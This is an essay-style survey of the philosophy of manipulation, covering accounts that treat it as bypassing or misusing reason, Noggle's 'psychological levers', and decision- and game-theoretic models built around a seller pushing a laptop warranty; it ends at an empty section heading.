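# Manipulation and reasons: decision-theoretic accounts, game-theoretic accounts, and responsibility

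## Influence, reasons and choice: the concepts needed

Manipulation is influence that falls between honest persuasion and coercion. The manipulator gets people to do something without giving them honest grounds for it and without forcing them. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation for its own sake. One of the earliest sustained discussions came from medical ethics, where the worry is that a patient manipulated into agreeing has not really consented. Advertising, electoral politics and persuasive technology have since supplied more cases, and no definition is generally accepted.

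The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes a case from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A patient needs a drug but does not want to take it. His doctor could explain why it is necessary until he agrees, or she could coerce him. Instead, she makes it clear that a refusal will upset her. The patient is still not convinced that taking the drug is the best course, but he feels intimidated, thinks that agreeing will improve relations with his doctor, and takes it.

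### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

Here the doctor is the influencer and the patient is the target. In rational persuasion, the influencer gives the target considerations that he offers as true and relevant. Coercion uses force, or a threat that leaves the target no acceptable alternative. Faden, Beauchamp and King count the doctor's behaviour as manipulation because it fits neither description. The patient has not changed his mind about the drug, and he could refuse it without overwhelming difficulty, though refusing would be awkward.

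Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, also writing about medicine, tried to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. On their view, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince the target in good faith and instead tries to engineer agreement by exploiting weak points in the target's motivation. It becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. They therefore separate manipulation from persuasion by what the influencer is trying to do, and from coercion by how hard the target would find it to refuse.

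Joel Feinberg instead placed techniques of influence on a single scale of force, with compulsion at one end and persuasion, enticement and simple requests at the other. This scale fits the doctor's case well enough but fits lying badly, since a successful liar need not press anyone. Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion differently, holding that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The doctor's case is hard to classify by that test. She has changed her patient's options, because refusing now means upsetting her, and it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong in how he weighs them.

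The range of everyday tactics explains some of this disagreement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another, and he has already tried giving her reasons. He might now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or let her see that he will sulk if she goes her own way. People readily call all of these manipulation, but whether a tactic counts can depend on the details. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. Manipulation also cannot be defined as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, because that would include Feinberg's simple requests, and asking a friend for a lift is not manipulation.

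Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, treats these tactics as part of a wider range of influence. He starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, on which one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she would not otherwise do. Rational persuasion, coercion, physical force and a child's nagging for an ice cream all count as power on that definition. We therefore cannot tell from a change in someone's conduct alone which kind of influence was used, or whether anyone has a complaint.

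### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. For example, if manipulation is defined as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate form of influence, which hardly anyone would accept.

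In a variant of the story, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who must find it. If he guilt-trips her into revealing the location, he has manipulated her, and most people will think he was right to. On one view, manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, but the lives at stake here outweigh the wrong. On another view, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and it lapses in a case like this one. If an honest method would work equally well, Irving has a moral reason to prefer it on the *pro tanto* view, but he may have none on the presumption view.

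The word "manipulation" carries disapproval, and writers disagree about how an account of manipulation should handle this. Noggle describes two approaches. Marcia Baron treats the disapproval as something that a good account must explain, while Allen Wood recommends using the word as a plain description and leaving the moral assessment for afterwards. Wood warns against definitions like that of "murder", which means wrongful killing and so makes the act wrong by definition. In Wood's descriptive sense, saying that a seller manipulated a customer leaves open whether the seller did wrong and how far the customer is responsible for what she then did.

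### Ordinary and global manipulation

Writers on free will and moral responsibility often use "manipulation" for something far more drastic. In their examples, a neuroscientist, a supernatural being or a team of brainwashers reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, including values and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this "global manipulation" and calls tactics like Irving's "ordinary manipulation".

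Philosophers use the global cases to test theories. Most people feel that the victim of such reprogramming does not act freely. Incompatibilists, who think that nobody could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything that follows, argue that living in such a universe is relevantly like being that victim. *Manipulating Responsibility* describes a more general method, which is to imagine a manipulated person who meets every condition that a theory treats as sufficient for responsibility but still seems not to be responsible. Such a case is a counterexample to the theory.

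For that purpose, one imagined case is enough, however far-fetched. Ordinary manipulation mostly leaves people's values unchanged, so it would be a mistake to apply a verdict about the reprogrammed victim directly to a man who gave in to his doctor. But part of that verdict may still apply. If total reprogramming removes all of a person's freedom, perhaps a guilt trip removes a little of it. Few philosophers have examined this connection.

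### Reasons, beliefs and desires

People often say that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, a claim that is hard to assess without some idea of what reasons are. A reason for acting, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, is "a consideration that counts in favour of" the act. Philosophers call these considerations normative reasons to distinguish them from motivating reasons, the considerations a person acts on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. That fact both favours the tax and motivates her. If the benefit to her husband's low-sugar drinks company motivates her instead, her motivating reason does not justify the tax.

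In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) uses a jump into a canal to show that someone can have either sort of reason without the other. Someone may jump because of a belief that seems to give him a reason, when he has none. If he has not noticed that the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump that does not affect his thinking.

Deceivers deliberately create a gap between the reasons that favour an act and the reasons that motivate it. In Shakespeare's play, Iago gets Othello to believe that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Nothing favoured killing her. Othello's motivating reason was her supposed infidelity, while the reason that explains the killing is a fact about him, that he believed she had been unfaithful.

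A belief represents the world as being a certain way. A desire, in the broad sense used here, is any attitude in favour of something. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an agent's "primary reason" consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that an action is intentional when this pair causes it in the right way. Most philosophers now resist the idea that motivating reasons are mental states. They point out that Othello deliberates about what Desdemona has done, not about his own beliefs.

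One remaining disagreement is whether someone who is deceived, as Othello was, acts for a reason. On one view, Othello's reason was a false proposition, so he did act for a reason. On the other, only facts can be reasons, so he had merely an apparent one. The dispute affects what someone can mean by saying that a deceiver bypassed the target's reason, because Othello reasoned on both views but responded to a reason only on the first.

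A related distinction is between what people ought to do given all the facts and what they ought to do given what they know or believe. Judith Thomson's example is a light switch that, through an unforeseeable coincidence, will badly burn the neighbour if you flip it. You should leave the switch alone given the facts, but you may flip it given what you know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons, judgements about rationality and culpability are more closely tied to the agent's perspective. A deceived person can therefore act sensibly given what she believes, even when the facts count against what she does.

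### A decision problem: Ana and the warranty

Decision theory puts beliefs and desires into numbers. A decision problem has a list of acts open to the agent, a list of states of the world that she does not control, and an outcome for each combination of act and state. She assigns a probability to each state and a value, or utility, to each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it:

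EU(*A*) = *p*(*S*₁)·*u*(*O*₁) + *p*(*S*₂)·*u*(*O*₂) + … + *p*(*S*ₘ)·*u*(*O*ₘ)

Here *O*₁ is the outcome if she does *A* and the state is *S*₁, and so on for the rest. Expected utility theory requires her to choose an act that maximizes this sum. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home. The year on the boat has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. These two states are equally likely, so the boat has an expected utility of 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100 in either state, so the theory requires choosing the boat.

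Ana is buying a laptop, and the seller offers her a warranty for 100 that covers a repair in full. One laptop in ten fails, and a repair without the warranty costs 600. The seller earns a commission if Ana buys the warranty.

| | Laptop fails (10%) | Laptop works (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the warranty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decline it | 600 | 0 | 60 |

If only expected cost matters, Ana should decline the warranty, because she would pay 100 to avoid an expected expense of 60. The warranty would save her money on average only if the failure rate exceeded one in six.

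Ana may care about more than expected cost. Thoma reports a rule from the decision theorist James Joyce that the description of an outcome must mention any circumstance that would make the agent prefer the outcome with it to the same outcome without it. "Pays 600" may leave out that Ana could not then pay her rent. If losing 600 would be more than ten times as bad for her as losing 100, the warranty is worth buying at the true failure rate, and people buy insurance for such reasons without anyone tricking them. So Ana's buying the warranty does not by itself show that the seller manipulated her.

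The theory also takes Ana's beliefs as given. In their encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson describe it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Suppose Ana comes to believe that three laptops in ten fail. On that belief, her expected repair cost is 180, so paying 100 to avoid it is rational. The table doesn't show how she arrived at the failure rate. She would do the same calculation and make the same purchase whether it came from an honest mistake, a misprinted leaflet or a lie from the seller.

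Other people can use the calculation too. As Thoma notes, an observer who knows enough about someone's probabilities and utilities can predict what she will do. A seller who can predict how Ana's choice varies with what she believes and wants can use this knowledge to try to influence her.

### A game: Ana and the seller

Whether the laptop fails doesn't depend on what Ana thinks, but the seller chooses what to say with her likely response in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses this difference to distinguish decision theory from game theory. Decision theory treats what happens outside the agent's control as "moves of nature". In game theory, what happens outside her control depends on other agents who are also deliberating, so each player has to work out how the others will reason, knowing that they are doing the same about her.

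A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each combination of strategies. In the stag hunt, two hunters have lost sight of each other, and each must decide whether to keep hunting the stag or settle for a hare. A shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter. A hare is worth 1, and a hunter can catch one alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

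A player's best response is the strategy that does best for her given what the others do. If the other hunter stays with the stag, staying is her best response, because it gives her 2 rather than 1. If the other goes for a hare, her best response is to do the same. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares, even though each hunter would be better off if both hunted the stag. So there may be more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Which one the hunters reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

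A full description of a game also covers what the players know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes uncertainty about the structure of the game, such as the other players' payoffs, from uncertainty about which moves they have already made, what they will do and what they are thinking. Both kinds can arise in the shop. Ana may not know about the commission, and the seller may know more than she does about how often this model breaks. He may also change his pitch depending on whether he thinks she suspects him. If she realises that he would recommend the warranty with any laptop, his recommendation gives her no information about this one.

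The difference between the two theories is easy to overstate. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Robert Stalnaker's view that games need no special concept of rationality. On this view, other people's actions, like the weather, are among the "facts about an uncertain world", and a player forms beliefs about them and maximises expected utility as before. Ana could include the seller in her own decision problem, with "he is exaggerating" as one of the states. But to give that state a probability, she would have to think about what he wants and what he expects her to believe, which is how a player in a game reasons.

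The contrast that matters for manipulation is therefore in how to model the target. In a decision problem, Ana's choice follows from a probability and a set of values. In a game, she also reasons about the person supplying these inputs and may discount them. "Decision-theoretic" and "game-theoretic" are not settled names for schools in the philosophy of manipulation, and sorting accounts under them is largely reconstruction. Many tactics can be modeled both ways. Irving's guilt trip changes how much Tonya minds going her own way, which is an input to her decision, but whether it works may also depend on what she thinks he is trying to do.

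## Manipulation as bypassing or misusing reason

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, rejects the view that manipulation works by bypassing the target's reasoning, but grants that this is the dominant view in the literature, if there is one. The view is natural because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, which works through the target's reasoning.

Subliminal advertising, as people imagine it, provides the best support for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Suppose a message urging people to drink Coke could make them buy one without noticing the message or thinking about the purchase. Almost everyone would call that manipulation, and the obvious explanation is that the buyers' judgement played no part. Real subliminal messages almost certainly have nothing like this power, but the argument depends only on the imagined case. The idea might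 also explain why manipulation is wrong. Giving someone reasons treats her as able to judge for herself, and bypassing her judgement does not.

Robert Noggle points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation that writers who say manipulation bypasses or misuses reason do not always say whether they mean this as a definition. A definition has to cover the clear cases without also covering influence that nobody minds. Noggle is not neutral, since he defends a rival account on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, but readers can check his test cases themselves. In work on moral responsibility, such as *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, "bypassing" has a separate use that concerns how a person acquired her values.

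### Influence without deliberation

Gorin describes people's rational capacities as their abilities to revise their beliefs by basic logic, judge their options by their own beliefs and values, adjust these when they learn something new, and act on their view of what they have most reason to do. On the most literal version of the bypassing account, a manipulator uses a method that engages none of these abilities.

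Some philosophers' examples fit the idea of bypassing reason exactly. In one by Alfred Mele, a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her into having the values of a tireless scholar. Hypnosis and conditioning would also fit if they were as effective as films make them seem. Eric Cave adds influence that engages unconscious motives, though he does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

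Ordinary manipulators seldom have such methods. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty or exaggerates the advantages of his plan, she still thinks about what to do. In an example from Gorin, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical about God's existence. Some voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him for that reason. Jones has plausibly manipulated them, but his plan depends on their drawing that conclusion. Similarly, if the seller lies to Ana about how often laptops fail, he relies on her to conclude that the warranty is worth buying.

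### Hidden influence

A less demanding version requires only that the influence escape the target's conscious reasoning. If she does not notice it, she cannot take it into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces this idea to the political theorist Alan Ware, who in 1981 described manipulation as influence that the target does not know about or does not understand. The best-known form comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 2019 defined manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily notice.

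This version handles many cases that the literal one misses. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A patient may think hard about the operation and never notice that the wording affected her. Misdirection and gaslighting also depend on the target not noticing what is happening. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, the hidden-influence view explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, because people cannot reflect on an influence they have not noticed.

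If manipulation is hidden influence, it matters a great deal what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the origin of the message. If the origin must be open, any influence from a generative AI system counts as manipulative unless someone has labelled it as AI-generated, even if it consists of a sound argument. If the mechanism must be open, nearly all influence counts, since few people know what happens in their minds when a good argument convinces them.

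Open tactics are a more serious difficulty for the hidden-influence view. Nagging is hard to miss, and people usually notice peer pressure and guilt trips too. A defender could say that Tonya sees the guilt trip but not how strongly it moves her. But people often do not see how strongly honest appeals move them either, so this does not distinguish guilt trips from honest appeals. The defender could also deny that these tactics are manipulation. That may be acceptable for nagging, which is perhaps only annoying, but a theory that excludes guilt trips leaves out a standard example of manipulation.

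### Hidden intentions

Perhaps manipulation requires the influencer to hide his purpose but not his method. Radim Belohrad takes this view, holding that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2020) considers a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing material to look like utility bills. The recipients can see the envelope, but its appearance misleads them about what the sender wants. On Whitfield's definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he thinks she already wants, using methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them.

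The hidden-intent version also fits a practice that Massimo Renzo describes in a paper on manipulation in war. Governments sometimes conceal that a war is for financial or strategic advantage, because the public would not support it if it knew. Citizens know that their government is trying to win them over and can see how it is doing so. But they don't know the war's true purpose, so they have less reason to examine the official case closely.

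Nagging is a problem for Whitfield's definition too, even though it requires only that the influencer be able to deny his intentions plausibly. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone wants them to buy it, and they know it, so he could not plausibly deny his aim and has no need to. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke are equally open about their aim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects, it is not obvious that such pressure works, or counts as manipulation, only when the person applying it has deniability.

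### Non-rational influence

Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions suggests a version of the account that does not require secrecy. The target may know about the influence and may deliberate, but the influencer has added something non-rational to her deliberation, such as guilt, fear or the wish for peace and quiet. This version covers guilt trips and a teenager's nagging as well as framing effects.

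This account also covers a lot of innocent influence. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's examples are graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking and of texting while driving. They work by frightening or disgusting viewers and may tell them nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulative. Appeals to the Golden Rule often ask people to imagine being on the receiving end, which may move them more by feeling than by fact. Klenk credits Noggle with another example, dressing up for a job interview. One smart outfit is very weak evidence of what an applicant will be like at work. If the clothes influence the interviewer at all, they therefore do so non-rationally, but few people would accuse the applicant of manipulation.

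If we call all of this manipulation and add that some manipulation is harmless, we still need to know what separates the harmless kind from the rest, which is roughly what we wanted from a definition of manipulation. We could also stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Someone who feels no fear of lung cancer has arguably failed to grasp a reason against smoking, so the smoking warnings would then count as rational persuasion. But in another of Gorin's cases, officials want a law that will strengthen their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They frighten the public through a compliant press and then present the law as a security measure. Both the officials and the health authority use fear, and broadening our conception of reason does not help us tell which of them is manipulating people.

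The difference seems to be that the warnings help people see a danger accurately, while the officials' statements make people give too much weight to security. Jason Hanna builds this difference into his account by describing at least some kinds of manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The warnings are not manipulative in this sense, because they make deliberation better or at least no worse.

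A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, but he can still be at fault for choosing the order to get the answer he wants. A common defence of framing holds that this choice cannot be manipulative, because some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with the example of a crowded subway car in which passengers cannot help bumping into one another. One passenger, on his way to a job interview, deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He is at fault even though some bumping was unavoidable.

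### Gorin's argument from good reasons

In Hanna's description, the manipulator still uses non-rational means, but Gorin argues that manipulators need not do so. He rejects the claim that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the rational capacities. Jones's campaign already shows that manipulators need not bypass these capacities, so Gorin has to show that they need not subvert them either. He tries several meanings of "subvert", each wider than the last, and for each looks for a manipulator it does not cover.

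Subverting someone's reasoning might mean putting her into a state in which she cannot reason properly, as the officials do with fear, but a manipulator may also exploit a weakness that is already there. Ms Jackson, who is ninety and has at most six months to live, wants a costly treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Her doctor thinks that the treatment would be futile and that a younger or healthier patient should have it, and he has already decided not to provide it. To avoid hurting her by telling her this, he says that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides that it is too risky. He has used a bias she already had, without frightening or confusing her.

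Gorin therefore considers a second meaning, on which the manipulator prevents the target's reasoning from fulfilling its function, which is to serve the target's own ends. Ms Jackson believes that no attempt to extend her life or improve her health is futile. Her doctor's wording of a statistic led her to give up a treatment that her values supported, so her reasoning failed to serve her ends.

The next case does not fit even this account. Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that life would be meaningless without God and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself, as James intended. James never interferes with Jacques's thinking, and Jacques acts on his own beliefs and values.

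One reply is that Jacques was wrong to think that he had no reason to live. On a still wider view, reasoning works properly only when it leads people to do what they actually have reason to do, whatever they believe. Claudia Mills holds a similar view, on which a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. James did not quite do that, because Jacques already held the mistaken belief, but James did exploit it. Mills also remarks that manipulators treat reasons as tools and care only about whether they work. Gorin uses this remark to argue against her account, since a person who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

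To show this, Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. Not confident that she will believe it, he spends the time earning her trust. He gives her sensible advice and sound arguments, makes true and easily checked claims, and criticises other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin holds that the man was manipulating his friend throughout, and that if she read his journal a year later she could reasonably say so. Yet his advice was good, and she had good reason to follow it. She even had good reason to trust him, because he was doing everything he could to help her form true beliefs and would never actually tell her the lie.

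One could reply to Gorin that the man was only preparing to manipulate his friend, and that her decisions during those two months were as sound as they seemed. Gorin's second case is less open to this reply because the plan succeeds. A presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming, but she knows that she would lose if she made it central to her campaign. She asks pollsters which policies are most popular, argues persuasively for those, wins, and then pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so people who voted for her because of them voted for good reasons. However, both Green and the man in the first case hide their aims, so the cases count more strongly against the claim that manipulation subverts reasoning than against Belohrad's and Whitfield's claim that it hides intentions.

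In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it may leave the target's rationality intact. If the warranty seller recommends the warranty with every laptop, he will sometimes be right. But his advice does not track Ana's reasons for buying one, because he would give the same advice however reliable the laptop was. The would-be liar's good advice also fails to track reasons, because he gave it only to earn trust.

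This definition moves the fault from the target's thinking to how the influencer chooses what to say. That is an advantage in the cases just described, but the definition may again count wearing a suit to an interview as manipulation. Most applicants wear one to make a good impression, whether or not they are right for the job. If that amounts to deliberately failing to track the employer's reasons, the definition is too broad. Klenk would drop "deliberately" and ask only whether the influencer disregarded the target's reasons, which makes the definition even broader.

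### Renzo: turning the target's reason against her

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator does this by using the target's own capacity to respond to reasons. Her practical agency, in Renzo's phrase, is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself".

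Suppose a patient takes a drug that he needs, but does so to please his doctor. With its clause about wrong reasons, Renzo's account can explain why this is manipulation even though it does the patient good.

Renzo's change from "bypass" to "misuse" gives the target's reasoning a different role. On a bypassing account, the influencer succeeds by avoiding her reasoning, whereas on Renzo's account he could not succeed without it. The lying seller needs a customer who, like Ana, pays attention to probabilities, and Iago needs Othello to draw conclusions from a dropped handkerchief.

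The accounts also disagree about which cases are central. The perfect subliminal advertisement was the clearest example of a bypass, but on Renzo's account it is a marginal case of manipulation at best, because it makes no use of the buyer's capacity to respond to reasons. It could still be a serious wrong, perhaps closer to drugging someone than to deceiving her.

Whether manipulation bypasses reason or misuses it affects what is wrong with it. Many writers say that manipulators treat people as things. Mills, for example, says that they use reasons as "causal levers". The thought goes back to Kant, who held that we must never treat the humanity in a person merely as a means and regarded rational agency as central to that humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* mentions similar complaints about medical research, the management of employees and criminal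 punishment. Renzo argues that manipulation is a special form of this wrong. Someone who stands on another person's shoulders to see over a wall uses that person's body, whereas a manipulator uses the other person's ability to deliberate and choose, which Kant's principle protects. Renzo can explain the Kantian wrong in this way only because he denies that manipulators bypass reason.

But some manipulators want to help. Suppose that Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to be serving her ends, not his own. Renzo replies that Irving has made her happiness his end and imposed it on her, without treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends. This reasonably explains what Tonya could resent. However, someone who locked the door to keep her from going back would also impose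 an end on her. Manipulation must then differ in using her own deliberation, which is less clearly objectionable when she has chosen the purpose herself.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the search for a wrong that all manipulation shares. He argues that deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy are each absent from some cases, and concludes that manipulation is not even *pro tanto* wrong. One of his examples is someone who soothes a friend's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes well. Renzo could answer that this is manipulation only if the person intends the friend to fall short in responding to her reasons. They therefore disagree partly about how widely to use the word "manipulation".

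### Which reasons?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's depend on what counts as falling short, and people have several kinds of reasons. If Ms Jackson's reasons depend on her own values, her doctor's wording led her to fall short, because those values favoured the treatment. If her reasons include what is fair to other patients, and the doctor is right about that, he led her to the decision she had most reason to make. Perhaps she made it for the wrong reason, but then a defender of the account needs to specify which reason would have been the right one.

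A similar problem arises over whether to judge a person's reasons by the facts or by her beliefs. Ana's purchase is sensible given what the lying seller has told her, so an account based only on her beliefs would miss one of the plainest kinds of manipulation. An account based only on the facts has trouble with a liar who happens to be right. Suppose the seller believes that one laptop in ten fails but tells Ana that three in ten do, which turns out to be true. Going by expected cost, she then has good reason to buy the warranty, and she buys it for that reason. The seller still tried to manipulate her, and explaining this requires considering what he believed when he spoke. Renzo mentions the manipulator's intention, which helps, but an intention to make someone fall short also needs a standard for falling short.

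Some reasons exist only because the influencer created them. The doctor gave her patient a reason to take the drug when she let him see that refusing would upset her. If it is a proper reason, he responded to it properly, and it is hard to say how he fell short. If it is not, we need a principle that excludes it without also excluding the reasons created by honest offers, such as an employer's offer of a bonus for working on Sunday.

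A standard of rationality can also be too high. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people are from the rational ideal. Ana would probably have reasoned imperfectly even without the seller's influence. To show that he manipulated her, we have to compare her with an ideal reasoner and also ask what he contributed to her mistake or how he took advantage of it.

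Despite these difficulties, Noggle finds it plausible that manipulation is hostile to reason. Ana's seller does not want her to weigh the warranty by the true failure rate, and the nagging teenager does not care whether his parents think he needs a phone. But the seller still needs Ana to weigh something, and the teenager needs his parents to prefer a quiet house. "Bypass" is the wrong word for what they do, because both rely on the target to make a choice.

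## Interference between desire, reason and choice

If the seller and the teenager both depend on the target to make a choice, we can follow that choice step by step and look for where the influencer interferes. A person starts with beliefs and desires, weighs each consideration, judges which act is best, and usually acts on that judgment. Philosophers of manipulation mostly describe these steps in words. Representing them numerically, as decision theory does, is a reconstruction, but it lets us distinguish tactics that look alike from the outside.

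### Three ways to sell Ana a warranty

Left to herself, Ana would decline the warranty, because it costs 100 and her expected repair bill is only 60. Suppose for now that she cares only about the money. Declining then counts with her as a cost of

*w* × *p* × 600

where *p* is how likely she thinks a failure is, and *w* is how heavily she counts the loss, with 1 as its due weight. If the result is more than 100, she will think it better to buy.

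The seller could change *p* by telling her that her laptop comes from a batch in which 25% fail, which raises her expected repair bill to 150. Or he could change *w* by telling her about customers who lost everything, until she is frightened enough to count the loss double. She still believes that one laptop in ten fails, but she now treats declining as if it cost 120. He could also leave both unchanged and press her for forty minutes, until she buys the warranty while still thinking that she shouldn't.

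| What the seller does | *p* | *w* | Cost of declining, as Ana counts it | What Ana thinks best | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1 | 60 | Decline | Declines |
| Invents a bad batch | 25% | 1 | 150 | Buy | Buys |
| Frightens her | 10% | 2 | 120 | Buy | Buys |
| Wears her down | 10% | 1 | 60 | Decline | Buys |

Standard decision theory does not represent *w* separately. It would treat the frightened Ana as someone for whom losing 600 is twice as bad, which makes buying the right choice for her. To say instead that she overcounts the loss, we have to assume that there is a weight she ought to give it and that fear has made her give it more.

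### Levers and their settings

In *Manipulative Actions*, the best-known account of this kind, Noggle (1996) compares the manipulator to someone who adjusts the target's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to those relevant to her situation. Desires should conform to her beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters most in it. To act manipulatively is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further away if it is already off.

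The invented batch moves the lever of belief, as does a charity's silence about how much of each donation goes on its managers' salaries. The seller's frightening stories move the lever of emotion. In a similar case from Noggle, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is anxious because her employer may lay people off. Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. He tells her nothing false or new, but he makes an irrelevant fact more prominent in her mind. In another example, Hansel sulks about where to eat when it is Gretel's turn to choose. She already knows what he prefers, and he sulks to make his preference count for more than he himself thinks it should.

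This account also counts as non-manipulative some influence that was a problem for bypassing accounts. A vivid description of starving children may work mainly on the listener's feelings. But if the speaker wants her to give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and not manipulation. The test is whether the influencer is trying to move the other person toward or away from what he thinks is the right response.

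Noggle points out that Mills's view, on which manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones, gives nearly the same results for beliefs. The invented batch is one such reason. Her view applies less well to a seller who wears Ana down, because he has stopped offering reasons. Barnhill makes a similar objection in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft, with the case of a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will incline buyers to make an offer. The homeowner gives no argument, but the smell of a house on one afternoon is a poor basis for buying it. A baker who puts cookies in an open window is not manipulating anyone, since a good smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie.

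Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her cases, a father wants his daughter Janice to save her money, so he keeps telling her that her trip to Brazil will make her parents sick with fear, and she cancels it out of guilt. In a fictional case, an adviser tells a president who is unsure about invading a country that looking tough will get him re-elected, and he invades. Janice feels too much guilt and the president too little, so both fall short of the ideals for emotion. Barnhill thinks that only the father manipulates, and that the adviser has merely given information and advice to someone who cares too much about himself.

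Barnhill therefore adds a condition that the target must fall short in a way that typically goes against the target's own interests, or is likely to in the circumstances. Because the condition concerns the kind of failing and not its result, a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine still manipulates him, even though the medicine is good for him. Not everyone will share Barnhill's judgement about the president, since someone who inflames another person's selfishness to start a war may be doing more than giving advice.

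Barnhill also excludes plain lying from manipulation, while admitting that this may look ad hoc. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, denies that all deception is manipulation. In his example, a grumpy man falsely tells a passer-by that he does not know the way to the market, only because he wants to avoid a conversation. The man deceives the passer-by but has no interest in how the passer-by's mind works. If Barnhill and Cohen are right, giving someone a false belief is not enough to manipulate them. The warranty seller differs from the grumpy man because he has worked out what Ana will do with the figure.

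According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cave distinguishes "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives of which the person is unaware, and he calls it motive manipulation when an influencer engages the unconscious ones. Suppose that Ana craves the approval of confident people without knowing it, and the seller's manner plays on this. If we asked Ana what she cared about, she would not mention the seller's approval. Cave's distinction matters because an economist who inferred her utilities from her purchases would record only that buying was worth more to her than declining, whether her motive was conscious or not.

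### Pressure as weakness of will

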